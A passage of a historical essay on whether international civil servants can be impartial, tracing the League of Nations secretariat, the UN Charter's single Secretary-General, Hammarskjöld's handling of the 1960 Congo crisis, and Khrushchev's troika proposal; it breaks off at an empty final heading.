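# The Soviet troika proposal and the claim that no international official can be impartial

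## The United Nations executive before 1960

The Soviet troika proposal would have replaced the Secretary-General of the United Nations, the single official at the head of its staff, with three people, one each from the Western, socialist and neutral states, who could act only when all three agreed. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet premier, proposed it to the General Assembly in September 1960, arguing that no single person could be impartial between the blocs. He told the American columnist Walter Lippmann, "While there are neutral countries, there are no neutral men." Dag Hammarskjöld, the Swedish Secretary-General whom the plan would have removed, quoted Lippmann's article in his Oxford lecture *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact* (Hammarskjöld, 1961). He answered that a person with convictions can still act neutrally if he keeps them out of his official decisions. The disagreement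 matters to any agreement between rivals that needs somebody to carry it out. It now extends to whether a machine that judged compliance with a treaty could be impartial, or would only reproduce the partiality of the people who designed it.

### Two plans for the League's staff

The argument over whether international officials can be impartial began with the League of Nations, some forty years before Khrushchev's speech. The victors of the First World War set up the League in 1919 and 1920, and the United Nations later replaced it. The League's founding treaty, the Covenant, provided for a Secretary-General and a permanent staff, the Secretariat, but left open whether they would serve the League or their own governments.

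Maurice Hankey, secretary to the British cabinet, drew up the first detailed plan for the League of Nations' secretariat while considering an offer to become its Secretary-General. *Internationalism as an Organisational Practice* (Moraes, 2020) reconstructs the plan from the League's archives. Each of the nine states on the League's Council, its executive body, would have its own section at headquarters under a national "principal secretary". The state's foreign ministry would lend the section its staff, a practice known as secondment. The Secretary-General, with a deputy and a few clerks, would serve the nine. Hankey had helped to organise the Allied councils of the First World War on similar lines. His scheme did not require anyone to be impartial, since each official would speak for a government and the League would do whatever the governments had agreed.

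Hankey turned the post down in April 1919. It went to Eric Drummond, a Foreign Office official, who at the end of May submitted a plan that divided the staff by subject, such as economics and finance, legal matters, and treaties. His chart still marked posts as English, French or American, but the holder of a post worked on the League's business in that field and answered to the Secretary-General, whatever his nationality. Drummond said in 1931 that the alternative would have been "nothing more and nothing less than a permanent conference".

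Arthur Balfour, the British member of the League Council, gave the principle its standard wording in a report that Universal Rights Group's *The independence of the international civil service* dates to May 1920. He wrote that members of the Secretariat were "no longer the servants of the country of which they are citizens" and for the time being served only the League. The staff regulations then barred officials from seeking or receiving instructions from any government. Below, "international civil servant" means an official bound by that rule.

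The League also required its staff to stay out of political judgment entirely, a restriction the United Nations would loosen. The model was the British civil service, in which officials carry out what ministers decide. In 1921 a committee of the League's Assembly recommended that the Secretariat prepare the ground for decisions "without suggesting what these decisions should be". Drummond kept to this in public and never addressed the Assembly, but he carried confidential messages between governments in dispute. Moraes argues that much of what Drummond presented as technical work had considerable political influence.

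Hammarskjöld later pointed out that under the British pattern, an official can stay out of politics only while an authority above him can make the political decisions. A national cabinet can usually do this, but a council of quarrelling states often cannot, so the official must either make the decisions himself or leave them unmade.

### Governments and their nationals in Geneva

The highest levels of the Secretariat never fitted Balfour's description very well. The League reserved its top posts largely for nationals of the great powers. Ikonomou, a historian of the League, calls the Under-Secretary-General posts "ambassadorial positions", whose holders showed by their presence that their countries were willing to cooperate. When a great power left the League, its official left too, and the League appointed a Soviet Under-Secretary-General soon after the Soviet Union joined.

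Fascist Italy also tried to influence lower-ranking officials. On 11 June 1926 a group of Italian Fascists went to a meeting in Geneva in memory of Giacomo Matteotti, a socialist deputy whom Blackshirts had murdered two years before. A brawl broke out and someone fired a gun. Tollardo (2014), in *Italy and the League of Nations*, identifies five members of the Secretariat's senior division in the group, three of them still employed by the Italian state. An internal committee found that they had broken the staff rules but proposed no penalty, and Drummond told them mildly that they had been imprudent. Tollardo concludes that Drummond cared more about good relations with member states than about the proper working of his staff.

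In March 1927 a new Italian Under-Secretary-General, Giacomo Paulucci di Calboli, took charge of the League Secretariat's internal administration. He had spent four years as Mussolini's principal private secretary, according to his personnel file (UN Archives Geneva, *Mr. Paulucci di Calboli Barone (Marquis Giacomo)*). That May, The Spectator (1927) reported on a Mussolini bill that would let Italians work for the League only with their government's consent, which it could withdraw at any time without giving a reason.

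In 1930 Italy and Germany, which was then still a democracy, tried to change the structure of the League's Secretariat. They complained that Britain and France ran it between them. On a committee of thirteen reviewing its organisation, the Italian and German members proposed abolishing the post of Deputy Secretary-General and handing the political direction of the staff to the senior officials of the great powers, acting as a college. Lee (1977), in *The German Attempt to Reform the League*, shows that they were always a minority of two and that the German grievance was weaker than it sounded. A German diplomat counted nine German officials, as many as France had, but Germany lacked control at the top.

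The Italian side wanted more than a seat in a collective executive. *The League Secretariat*, a July 1930 note in the Spectator, described the minority report as an attempt to replace the international civil service with seconded national delegates, which was close to Hankey's plan of 1919. *League of Nations*, a press cable from that August, reported that the Italian government had attacked the "British conception" of officials who owed nothing to their governments. The attempt failed, and by early 1931 the committee had decided to leave the top posts as they were. Two dissatisfied powers had nevertheless asked for a shared executive thirty years before Khrushchev did, and for much the same reason: they believed that a nominally international staff worked for their rivals.

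The pressure on individuals had only partly succeeded by early 1938. In December 1937, the month Italy gave notice of leaving the League, Italian officials were summoned to their consulate. Dominion's *Italians at Geneva* (1937) reported that they were asked to resign, with a hint that those who stayed would have to take the consequences. Hansard (1938) records that Anthony Eden, the British Foreign Secretary, told Parliament in February 1938 that of 31 Italians on the staff the previous October, five had left and five more were due to go. Roughly two thirds had therefore not yet done what their government asked. Eleven Germans had also been on the staff that October, four years after Hitler's government announced its withdrawal from the League. Staying in a job does not prove impartiality, and some of those who stayed may have been useful to Rome or Berlin.

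The most serious failure was that of a Secretary-General, Joseph Avenol, a Frenchman who had succeeded Drummond in 1933. In the summer of 1940 he was convinced that Germany was winning the war. Having already dismissed most of the staff, he approached the Vichy regime, hoping to work with the Axis, and pressed his Irish deputy, Sean Lester, to resign. Lester stayed and took over the office that year. Most historians have treated Avenol as a nationalist unsuited to the job. Moraes thinks he was an internationalist of another kind, with his own idea of what the international order should be. If that is right, the case is a bigger problem for Drummond's design, because a ban on taking instructions does not stop an official from changing sides of his own accord.

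### The Charter's single Secretary-General

The states that founded the United Nations at San Francisco in 1945 kept the League's principle and gave the office much more to do. Two political bodies stand above it. The Security Council has primary responsibility for peace and security and can make decisions that bind every member state. In 1960, six of its eleven members were elected for two-year terms. The other five were permanent: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, whose seat the Nationalist government on Taiwan occupied. A substantive decision needed seven votes, and any permanent member could veto it by voting against it.

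The General Assembly includes every member state, with one vote each and no veto, but on questions of peace it can only make recommendations. Since 1950 it has been able to meet in emergency session when a veto has stopped the Security Council from acting.

Five articles of the Charter define the staff and its head. Article 97 makes the Secretary-General the "chief administrative officer" and has the General Assembly appoint him on the Security Council's recommendation, so each permanent member can veto a candidate. Some delegations at San Francisco wanted to remove the Council from the process, but the conference refused because an official with political duties needed the great powers' agreement at the start. It also rejected a three-year term as too short for his independence. Permanent members cannot use the veto against him once he is in office, because the Charter contains no procedure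 for dismissing him.

Article 98 of the UN Charter requires the Secretary-General to perform "such other functions as are entrusted to him" by the Security Council, the General Assembly, the Economic and Social Council and the Trusteeship Council. The League of Nations Covenant had no such clause. Article 98 allows the political bodies to give him a mandate, or formal instructions, during a conflict between states. He then uses his own discretion to decide whatever the mandate leaves unsettled.

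Article 99 goes further and lets the Secretary-General, on his own initiative, bring to the Security Council any matter that "in his opinion" may threaten international peace. Legal scholars have inferred a right to make inquiries and conduct informal diplomacy, since he could hardly form an opinion otherwise. According to Hammarskjöld, the idea for the article came mainly from the United States, whose planners first considered having both a President and a Secretary-General, then merged the two. He thought it reflected the American habit of placing authority in one chief executive.

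Article 100 of the Charter forbids the Secretary-General and his staff to seek or receive instructions from any government, and commits every member state not to try to influence them. The wording follows the League's regulations almost exactly. The drafters moved it into the Charter partly because of how German and Italian Fascists had behaved in Geneva. The Soviet Union was one of the four powers that proposed the article, and the conference accepted it unanimously.

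Under Article 101 of the UN Charter, the Secretary-General appoints the staff, putting efficiency, competence and integrity first and paying "due regard" to recruiting from as many parts of the world as possible. A commission that met in London to prepare the new organisation rejected, by a large majority, a proposal to require the consent of the candidate's government for each appointment. It also doubted that officials lent by their governments for short periods, and dependent on them for their careers, could put the international interest first.

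Articles 98 and 99 involve the Secretary-General in disputes where any step he takes will suit some states and offend others, while Article 100 forbids him to take direction from any of them. The League had avoided this combination. In *The Dag Hammarskjöld Legacy and Integrity in International Civil Service*, Corell (2020) concludes from his years as the organisation's chief lawyer that a Secretary-General who does the job properly will sometimes quarrel with a major power.

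The San Francisco conference also considered dividing the office. One proposal would have had deputies appointed in the same way as the Secretary-General. Its opponents replied that such deputies would answer to the bodies that had elected them rather than to the Secretary-General, so nobody would be responsible for the whole. The conference rejected the proposal, along with the broader idea of a "cabinet system" in which several people would share the administrative and political work. Hammarskjöld told this history in defence of his own position, so his emphasis calls for some caution. But the Charter supports him on the main point, since it provides for one Secretary-General and mentions no deputies.

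### Moscow, Washington and Trygve Lie

Trygve Lie of Norway, the first Secretary-General, lost the confidence of the Soviet Union and came under heavy pressure from the United States. When North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, the Soviet delegate was boycotting the Security Council over who held China's seat, and in his absence the Council called on members to help South Korea. Lie openly supported the decision. That autumn the Soviet Union vetoed his reappointment, and the United States said it would accept nobody else. The General Assembly then extended his term by three years on its own authority.

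Moscow had an argument for calling the extension illegal, since Article 97 requires a recommendation from the Council and the Council had made none. From February 1951 Soviet officials refused to deal with Lie as Secretary-General and addressed their letters to the Secretariat instead. He announced his resignation in November 1952. The boycott had shown that a great power could make the office nearly unworkable without any right to dismiss its holder. At that stage the Soviet Union objected to Lie and the way he had kept his post, but not yet to the idea of a single Secretary-General.

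The United States directed its pressure at the staff. In 1952 and 1953, at the height of the campaign against suspected communists in American public life, several US authorities held well-publicised investigations into the loyalty of Americans working at the New York headquarters. Hammarskjöld says that the charges concerned a small number of people and rested largely on inference, but that a larger principle was at stake. If a Secretary-General dismissed someone on the strength of a government's suspicions, without being shown the evidence, he would in effect be taking instructions from that government, which Article 100 forbids. The organisation took that position, and according to Hammarskjöld, the US government came to recognise it in its procedures for passing on information.

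Hammarskjöld's account is generous to his predecessor, Trygve Lie, who had in fact dismissed American officials for invoking their constitutional right not to answer a Senate subcommittee's questions. Both superpowers had therefore put pressure on the Secretariat's independence well before Khrushchev spoke. The American challenge was closer to Mussolini's attempt in 1927 to decide which Italian citizens an international body could employ.

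Hammarskjöld took over in April 1953, with the agreement of both the United States and the Soviet Union. The General Assembly and the Security Council soon began to use Article 98 of the Charter to delegate tasks to him on a scale that, he thought, virtually nobody at San Francisco had foreseen. In 1956, after Israel, Britain and France had attacked Egypt, the Assembly asked him to obtain the withdrawal of foreign forces and to plan a United Nations force, and then told him to organise and send it. In 1958 the Assembly asked him to make "such practical arrangements as would adequately help" in relation to Lebanon and Jordan, but gave little indication of what those might be. Member states could often agree only on vague wording like this, which left the contested choices to him. In July 1960 the Security Council gave him another broad mandate, to provide military assistance to the Congo.

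## The Congo operation and the charge of partiality, July to September 1960

The Congo became independent of Belgium on 30 June 1960 and within two weeks was close to collapse. Soldiers mutinied against their Belgian officers, Belgium sent in troops without the new government's consent, and Moïse Tshombe, who ran the rich mining province of Katanga, declared it a separate state. President Joseph Kasavubu and Prime Minister Patrice Lumumba asked the United Nations for military help. Hammarskjöld used his power under Article 99 to call a Security Council meeting, and on the night of 13 July the Council gave him his mandate.

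### What the Council asked for

The UN Security Council called on Belgium to withdraw its troops, according to the *Report of the Security Council to the General Assembly* (1961). It authorised Hammarskjöld to take the necessary steps, "in consultation with the Government of the Congo", to give that government military assistance until it judged that its own forces could do their job. The Council set Belgium no deadline, and did not say what the UN troops should do about Katanga or when they might use force.

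On 18 July, Hammarskjöld told the Council how he meant to settle important points it had left open. The UN Force was in the country with the government's consent and might be thought of as the government's arm in keeping order. But he alone would command it, under the Council's control. It could not join the government's soldiers in an operation, become a party to an internal conflict, enforce a political solution, or influence the political balance on which a solution depended. He set these terms partly because he thought member states would not lend troops on any others. He also excluded units from the Council's permanent members.

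It is hard to see how anyone could have obeyed both parts of this instruction, because helping a government recover its authority affects the political balance, and so does declining to help it.

The Council unanimously passed a second resolution on 22 July, but its members immediately interpreted it in different ways. The French delegate had voted for it because one of its sponsors had linked Belgian withdrawal to the return of order. The Soviet delegate said that restoring order was a matter for the Congolese government alone, and the Congolese delegate agreed. The resolution also asked all states not to undermine the Congo's territorial integrity, but gave no instructions for dealing with a province that had already seceded.

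### Whether to fight for Katanga

By 2 August UN troops had deployed in every province except Katanga. Hammarskjöld planned to send units there on 6 August but cancelled after his representative, Ralph Bunche, visited Elisabethville, the provincial capital, and it became clear that the troops would have to fight their way in.

He could have ordered them to do so, let the central government's soldiers go in with the UN's help, or accepted an offer from Sékou Touré, the president of Guinea, who wanted Guinean troops used in Katanga immediately. Instead, he stopped and asked the Council for instructions. He said that the Force could shoot only in self-defence, and that any wider use of it would need both the Council's authority and contingents whose governments accepted the change. He added that it would not help the Congolese if "Africans killed Africans".

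The delay suited Tshombe, who had more time to organise his state, and his Belgian supporters. Lumumba complained that Belgian opposition was keeping the UN out. President Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana said he would not tolerate a puppet state maintained by Belgian troops and designed to suit a mining company, and threatened to give the Congo armed help himself if the UN found no solution. Moscow wanted the Force's commanders replaced if they kept failing to carry out the Council's decisions. Even Tunisia's delegate, who generally supported Hammarskjöld, thought the Council should let the troops use their weapons to overcome armed resistance.

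On 9 August the Security Council adopted a resolution proposed by Tunisia and Ceylon by nine votes to none, with France and Italy abstaining. The Council told Belgium to leave Katanga immediately and declared that the UN Force had to enter the province. It also reaffirmed that the Force would not "be used to influence the outcome of any internal conflict". The Soviet Union voted in favour after giving up its own draft, which would have ordered Hammarskjöld to remove the Belgians by any means.

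Hammarskjöld has a good defence of this decision. He had told the Council that he lacked the authority to attack, and the Council, with the Soviet Union voting in favour, had sent him back without clearly granting it. The Soviet and Polish delegates could reply that they had never read the resolution so cautiously, since both had said in the debate that UN troops who met armed resistance were entitled to shoot.

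### The terms of entry

On 12 August Hammarskjöld flew to Elisabethville with two companies of Swedish soldiers under his personal authority. He had told Tshombe that there could be no conditions and no agreement, only a frank exchange of views. He could instead have gone in with the central government's representatives, as the deputy prime minister had asked before Bunche's visit, or stayed out until Tshombe recognised that government.

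That same day Hammarskjöld published his reading of the clause on internal conflicts, guided by the UN's experience in Lebanon in 1958. The Force could not subdue Katanga for the central government or pressure the province into any particular course. It would not carry the government's officials or soldiers there against the provincial authorities' wishes, and if they arrived by other means, it would protect them only as part of its general duty to keep order. But the Force had no right to stop the government from using its own resources against Katanga, so long as the government respected the Charter. The same rule applied to Katanga's dealings with the government. Hammarskjöld said this interpretation was his alone and not open to negotiation, though the Council could change it.

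This rule was impartial, if impartiality means applying the same rule whichever party gains or loses by it. But it greatly helped Tshombe, because refusing to help either side favours whoever already holds the ground. The government needed aircraft to reach Katanga, whereas Tshombe only had to stay there, with Belgian help already in place.

Lumumba objected to the rule itself in letters of 14 and 15 August. He argued that the July resolution had put the UN's resources at his government's disposal rather than setting up a neutral body, and that Hammarskjöld, by going to Tshombe without consulting Lumumba, had made himself a party to a conflict between a lawful government and a rebel one. He asked for aircraft, Congolese control of the airfields, the arms that Belgium had distributed in Katanga, and an all-African force there. Hammarskjöld refused to discuss what he called unfounded allegations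 and left for New York to put the matter to the Council. By then Lumumba had written that his government no longer had confidence in Hammarskjöld.

Lumumba had a stronger legal point than Hammarskjöld's reply acknowledged. The mandate of 14 July named only the government as a recipient of military assistance and did not give a secessionist province equal standing. But nearly four weeks later the Council had added the clause on internal conflicts, and a lawyer defending Hammarskjöld could fairly argue that the earlier text should be read in light of the later one.

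He defended the trip again six months later. In the *Security Council Official Records, Sixteenth Year, 935th Meeting* (1961), he says that he had discussed the trip with a Congolese delegation in New York that included the deputy prime minister, Antoine Gizenga, and that it got UN troops into Katanga and made the Belgian withdrawal possible. He also points out that no Council member proposed a resolution disapproving of it. That counts for less than he suggested, because a Western veto would have defeated such a resolution.

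Nkrumah's position was more awkward than Moscow's because Ghana had soldiers in the Force. On 11 August his government promised to leave them under UN command as long as the UN carried out its mandate, but warned that protecting an illegal regime in Katanga would breach that mandate. A week later Ghana's Chief of Defence Staff, answering complaints about his men, wrote that UN troops were in an impossible position because they lacked clear orders.

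### The airports and the radio station

On the evening of 5 September Kasavubu announced that he had dismissed Lumumba and asked Joseph Ileo, the president of the Senate, to form a government. Lumumba went on the radio and dismissed Kasavubu. The Council had told Hammarskjöld to act in consultation with the government of the Congo, but Kasavubu and Lumumba now each denied that the other belonged to it.

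UN officials in Leopoldville, the capital, then closed the radio station and closed the airports to all but UN traffic. The man in charge was Andrew Cordier, Hammarskjöld's American executive assistant, who was standing in for a few days. He could have left everything open and tried to contain any fighting, put guards on the radio station and given both men airtime, or taken instructions from whichever of them he thought was the lawful authority.

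Hammarskjöld explained the decision to the Council four days later (UN Security Council, *Security Council Official Records, Fifteenth Year, 896th Meeting*, 1960). He described the UN's part in the crisis as one of "utter discretion and impartiality". Both men had supporters in Leopoldville, he said, and hostile radio broadcasts by the two sides could have set off an uprising that the Force was too weak to control. Closing the airports, he said, ensured that the UN could keep operating whatever happened. His representatives had consulted none of the Congolese authorities because there was "nobody, really nobody" whom they could consult without taking sides. They had not consulted him either, but he fully endorsed their actions and took responsibility for them. He asked the Council to decide whether the closures should continue.

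The closures hurt Lumumba far more than Kasavubu. Lumumba was the better speaker and had already answered his dismissal on the radio, and he could no longer fly back his troops from the provinces. Kasavubu could still broadcast from Brazzaville, across the river in the former French Congo, where the government was friendly to him. Tshombe defied the closure of the airports, as Hammarskjöld complained in the same speech. If the American delegate was right that Moscow was sending Lumumba men and equipment, the closures obstructed that too, which suited Washington.

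There was a humanitarian case for preventing Lumumba's army from travelling by air. Hammarskjöld told the Council that Congolese soldiers in the Kasai region had killed hundreds of Baluba civilians at the end of August, including women and children sheltering in a mission school, and that the killings had the characteristics of genocide. But he did not give the killings as his reason for closing the airports. He mentioned them later in the speech, as an example of what the UN was facing, and then listed his complaints against Katanga so that nobody would think he was excusing it.

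Hammarskjöld also weakened his claim to have kept out of the quarrel between Kasavubu and Lumumba. His officials had instructions to do nothing that would pass judgement on either man's position. But he told the Council that under the constitution the president could dismiss a prime minister if responsible ministers countersigned, as two apparently had, and that a prime minister could never dismiss the president. He may well have been right about the law, but this was still a judgement on the point in dispute, and it went against Lumumba.

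The sharpest criticism from outside the Soviet bloc came from Gamal Abdel Nasser, president of the United Arab Republic, the union of Egypt and Syria. He spoke to Khrushchev in New York on 24 September, and a Soviet interpreter's notes of the meeting are in the Wilson Center Digital Archive as *Conversation Record of N.S. Khrushchev with G.A. Nasser in New York* (1960). Nasser said his troops in the Congo had refused to fire on Congolese soldiers when the UN command ordered them to seize the Leopoldville airfield. His government had then warned that it would withdraw the troops if the UN used them against the airfield or the radio station.

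### Seventy votes to none

The Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council draft from Ceylon and Tunisia that supported Hammarskjöld and would have required all military aid to go through the UN. The General Assembly then met in emergency session, where seventeen African and Asian states proposed a resolution asking Hammarskjöld to continue to take vigorous action under the Council's resolutions and to help the central government restore order and preserve the country's unity. It also asked states not to send arms or soldiers to the Congo except at the UN's request.

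The UN General Assembly's *General Assembly Official Records, Fourth Emergency Special Session, Plenary Meeting* (1960) lists the votes cast at the sitting that opened on the evening of 19 September. Seventy states voted in favour and none against. Eleven abstained: the Soviet Union, Ukraine and Byelorussia (which had their own seats), Albania, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Poland, Romania, France and South Africa. Ghana, Guinea and the United Arab Republic voted in favour, although their leaders had criticised the operation. The Soviet delegate, Valerian Zorin, had a rival draft that censured Hammarskjöld, but after an appeal from Ghana he did not put it to the vote. He also supported the ban on outside arms when the Assembly voted on that paragraph separately.

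The American delegate took the result as a clear statement of confidence in Hammarskjöld. Zorin said this was the American reading, not the sponsors'. India voted yes but said that any past misunderstandings could be corrected and that the UN must always uphold the central government. Lebanon, one of the sponsors, said it trusted Hammarskjöld's good faith but also told the Assembly that "no one can be absolutely impartial in the present complex situation", which was much of what Khrushchev was about to argue.

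Hammarskjöld had reason to take comfort from the vote. Several of the states that supported him had soldiers in the Congo and their own reasons to complain, and they could have abstained with the Soviet Union at little political risk. Their support is hard to reconcile with the claim that he was obviously an American agent. But the resolution did not mention the airports or the radio station, and many states voted for it mainly to keep the Cold War out of Africa, whatever they thought of Cordier's decision. The Congo had no vote. A majority can also approve of an official because he has favoured what it wants. Whether Hammarskjöld was impartial depends on whether he would have applied the same rule if it had helped the other side.

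### Lumumba's death

Colonel Joseph Mobutu, the army's chief of staff, announced in mid-September that he had "neutralised" both Kasavubu and Lumumba. Hammarskjöld again told his representatives to stand aside. UN soldiers guarded Lumumba at his official residence and stopped attempts to arrest him there. Lumumba still objected to some of what the UN had done, but he now depended on its guards, and on 7 November he issued a statement expressing full confidence in the Assembly and its Secretary-General.

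In late November 1960 Lumumba slipped out of his residence in Léopoldville and headed east, towards his supporters. Mobutu's soldiers caught him and imprisoned him at Thysville. On 17 January 1961 his captors flew him and two colleagues, Maurice Mpolo and Joseph Okito, to Katanga, where Tshombe's men killed all three the same day.

Hammarskjöld told the Council in February that the murders were a revolting crime. He said the UN had not known where Lumumba was after his escape. At its largest the Force had 20,000 men in a country nearly five times the size of France. It had neither the power nor the right to take Lumumba from the Congolese army by force, so Hammarskjöld had pressed Kasavubu for a proper legal process, and then both Kasavubu and Tshombe to return Lumumba to Leopoldville. He argued that all the UN's members were responsible for its failure to uphold legality, since the Assembly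 had endorsed his policy without a dissenting vote.

Much of this is persuasive, but it contrasts uncomfortably with what the UN did in September. UN officials had responded to the danger of a radio war within hours, without consulting anyone, under a general duty to keep order. Yet they concluded that the same mandate required them to stay out when an army officer pushed aside the government and later imprisoned the prime minister. The Byelorussian delegate had asked in the September debate why the UN did nothing about army units that were preventing parliament from meeting. Hammarskjöld could answer that closing a radio station takes much less force than fighting the Congolese army. Even so, he had interpreted his powers broadly in the first case and narrowly in the second, and both decisions worked against Lumumba.

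Two official inquiries later established that Western governments had worked against Lumumba. A US Senate committee reported in 1975 that the CIA had plotted to poison him, though it did not find that the agency had brought about his death. In 2001 a Belgian parliamentary commission concluded that some members of the Belgian government of the time bore moral responsibility for the circumstances that led to his death. These findings are damning for both governments, but they do not show that Hammarskjöld was a party to their plans.

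### Orders, sympathies and consequences

Khrushchev publicly charged that Hammarskjöld was knowingly serving the West. Spijkers, in *Hammarskjold's grave and legacy*, quotes him telling the Assembly on 23 September that the colonialists were "doing their dirty work in the Congo through the Secretary-General". Talking the next day to Nasser, a sympathetic listener, he offered no evidence for the charge. He called Hammarskjöld the American Secretary of State's deputy and claimed that Washington had even dictated the route by which heads of state walked to the Assembly's rostrum. Then he said that he had nothing against Hammarskjöld personally, who was far from the worst man for the job, and that Moscow would gladly accept him as the Western member of a three-man executive. He thought any single Secretary-General would end up doing what America wanted. This argument was about the office and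 did not depend on anyone having given Hammarskjöld orders.

Nasser's complaint was more careful and holds up better. He told Khrushchev that Hammarskjöld had acted in the Congo under powers given to him by the Security Council, but that much depended on the people who carried out its decisions, and most of them had favoured the West. Bunche and Cordier, who ran the operation in Leopoldville one after the other that summer, were both Americans. UN cables since opened to historians suggest that Cordier knew in advance of Kasavubu's plan to dismiss Lumumba, and that Hammarskjöld had told him that a collapse of authority would give him more freedom to act. Declassified American cables also report that Hammarskjöld privately described Lumumba as an obstacle to the operation. This evidence makes Hammarskjöld's statement that he "was not consulted" about the closures look incomplete, and it suggests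 that the men exercising discretion in September had a preference about who should win, though it does not show that he took instructions.

Any decision would have favoured somebody. Using force against Katanga would have helped Lumumba, and refusing to use it helped Tshombe. Closing the radio station helped Kasavubu, and leaving it open would have helped Lumumba. Sweden's delegate told the Assembly that a UN action could follow its mandate faithfully and still seem to some country to serve another. This is a fair defence against anyone who argues from results alone, but a biased official could use it as well as an honest one, so it cannot rule out the preference that the cables suggest among Hammarskjöld's staff.

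Nasser also told Khrushchev two stories that point to another explanation. After the Suez war, he said, the UN command refused to let Egyptian aircraft use an airfield in Sinai until Egypt sent a battalion. It also refused to admit an Egyptian governor to Gaza until Egypt announced that he would come with troops. Nasser said Lumumba's trouble was that he had no battalion to send. Nasser was hardly a disinterested witness, but events in the Congo fit his account fairly well. Tshombe threatened to fight and won a delay, then a promise that the UN would not subdue him. Mobutu had soldiers in the capital, and the UN stood aside. A weakly armed force that must avoid battle will tend to give way to whoever is ready to fight it, whatever its commanders think of capitalism or communism.

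## Khrushchev's demand for a three-member executive, September and October 1960

On 23 September 1960, in the same week that the General Assembly voted to support Hammarskjöld, Khrushchev turned the complaint about the Congo into a plan to abolish the post of Secretary-General and replace it with three people, one each from the members of the Western military blocs, the socialist states and the neutral states. The plan takes up only a few paragraphs near the end of a very long speech, which appears in the United Nations' *General debate*. He did not mind what the new body was called. He also suggested moving the UN's headquarters from New York to Switzerland, Austria or the Soviet Union.

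Other delegations objected, and Khrushchev spoke again on 3 October to answer them. This second speech, recorded in the United Nations' *882nd Plenary Meeting* (1960), contains most of his reasoning.

### One man for three groups of states

Khrushchev began by describing the Secretary-General's job. Between meetings of the Security Council and the Assembly, he said, one person directed the staff and "alone interprets and executes" what those bodies had decided. This was a fair description, since in August Hammarskjöld had published his own reading of the Council's clause on internal conflicts in the Congo and told everyone concerned that it was not open to negotiation.

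The states the Secretary-General acted for had changed since 1945. Khrushchev said that of the world's 3,000 million people, more than 1,000 million now lived in socialist countries and more than 1,000 million in newly independent neutral ones. These figures made his case look stronger than it was. More than half of the people he counted as socialist lived in China, whose communist government had no seat at the UN, and the Soviet bloc had nine of the Assembly's nearly one hundred votes. He also argued that the Soviet Union was by then at least as strong as the United States, and that an organisation that ignored this could not work.

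Khrushchev then claimed that no single official could bear in mind the interests of capitalist, socialist and neutral countries together. He cited an old saying that "there are not, and never were, any saints on earth". As evidence, he said Hammarskjöld had always upheld American interests, most recently in the Congo.

The word "always" does not fit what Khrushchev had told the Assembly ten days earlier, when he praised the UN for helping to repel the attack on Egypt in 1956 and for calling to order the powers that intervened in Lebanon and Jordan in 1958. Hammarskjöld had run the UN's part in both crises. The Egyptian case proves little, since Washington and Moscow both wanted the attackers out. The 1958 case is stronger evidence, because the powers that sent troops were the United States and Britain.

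Khrushchev had a better argument, which did not depend on anything Hammarskjöld had done. He asked the Assembly to imagine a Secretary-General from a socialist country. Khrushchev thought this person would express the most progressive ideas of the age, but admitted that the Western powers would understandably have no faith in him. He asked how they could then expect the socialist states to believe in the impartiality of a Western candidate. This is hard to answer if the Secretary-General must come from one side or the other. An official who settles disputes between rivals needs the confidence of both, and neither has much reason to rely on good character it cannot check.

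The comparison leaves out the possibility of a candidate from neither side, which is what Hammarskjöld was supposed to be. He was a Swede, and on 23 September Khrushchev had listed Sweden among the neutral capitalist countries with which the socialist states had good relations. On 3 October Khrushchev nevertheless described him as a representative of the Western powers. Khrushchev gave almost no reason why a citizen of a neutral country could not do the job, except that the neutral countries wanted their own interests protected too. He tried to give a fuller reason the following spring, in his remark to Lippmann about neutral men.

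Khrushchev also considered the simpler remedy of finding a better Secretary-General. He agreed that the UN could do this, but thought the same mistakes would happen again because nobody could be "the impartial representative of three different groups of states".

### Who would command an international army

Khrushchev's most serious worry was who would command a future international force. The Soviet Union and the Western powers were discussing disarmament on a very large scale, and both had accepted in principle that such a force should follow it. The Security Council would decide when to use the force. On 3 October Khrushchev asked who would command it. He argued that if the Secretary-General did, the choice of operations would depend on that official's moral convictions, and he refused to let the fate of millions rest on them. "Each of us has his own idea of conscience," he said, adding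 that the capitalist world, the communist world and the neutral countries each had their own code of ethics.

This objection differs from the charge that Hammarskjöld served the Americans. It would apply even to an honest commander, since he would order or refuse an attack for reasons that one side might find wrong or even incomprehensible. The stakes would also be much higher than in the Congo, where the UN Force was weak and a government that disliked its conduct could send aircraft and weapons to the side it preferred, as the American delegate accused Moscow of doing. After disarmament, no state would have an army capable of resisting the international one.

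Khrushchev said the same in private. On 24 September he told Nasser that the command of these forces was "a question of questions", according to the interpreter's notes in the Wilson Center Digital Archive. He feared the Americans might want to station an international force in the Soviet Union, and said it was better to live under the threat of missiles than of such a force with an American in charge. He said the powers could not settle disarmament until they had settled the question of the Secretary-General.

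The Soviet veto in the Security Council did not remove this fear. Moscow could block a mandate, but once it had let one through, it could not veto what the Secretary-General did with it. To have the Council correct him, it needed seven votes and the consent of every Western permanent member. This was roughly its position in August 1960, when it voted for a resolution on Katanga and then disliked how Hammarskjöld carried it out.

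A three-member executive would have given the Soviet Union a second veto, this one over carrying out decisions. Khrushchev does not seem to have stated a voting rule when he presented the plan. But he promised that the executive would never work against any group, and the only way to guarantee that is to let each group's member refuse. He defended the same principle in a speech in Moscow on 20 October, which Zorin (1960) sent to the Assembly as a UN document in *Letter dated 21 October 1960 from the Permanent Representative*. Khrushchev said the founders of the UN had been wise to give the Soviet Union a veto when capitalist states were a large majority, because the UN could survive only if the majority did not abuse its position.

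He did not discuss the risk in this guarantee. If the international force could act only when all three members agreed, a state that had secretly kept some of its weapons would be safe as long as its own group's member withheld agreement. Other states would have given up their armies on the understanding that someone would deal with cheats, so a commander who could never act might be as dangerous to them as one who acted wrongly.

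Nasser answered by describing Egypt's experience with a UN force after the Suez war. The force's commanders had given way over the Sinai airfield and Gaza only when Egypt sent or promised to send soldiers. Khrushchev said that neutral and socialist members of the executive would never have allowed this. Egypt's method would not have worked after disarmament anyway, because states would no longer have had armies to send.

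Earlier in the conversation Nasser had stressed the Secretary-General's mandate and staff. If these were what mattered, the UN could have tried tighter mandates and a more mixed staff before dividing the office. Khrushchev himself complained that the staffing was one-sided, and in his Moscow speech he emphasized that Cordier and Bunche were both Americans. A more mixed staff was feasible, since the Charter already called for wide recruitment. Tighter mandates were much harder to get, because the Council's members had written loose ones where they could not agree.

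### Impartiality and representation

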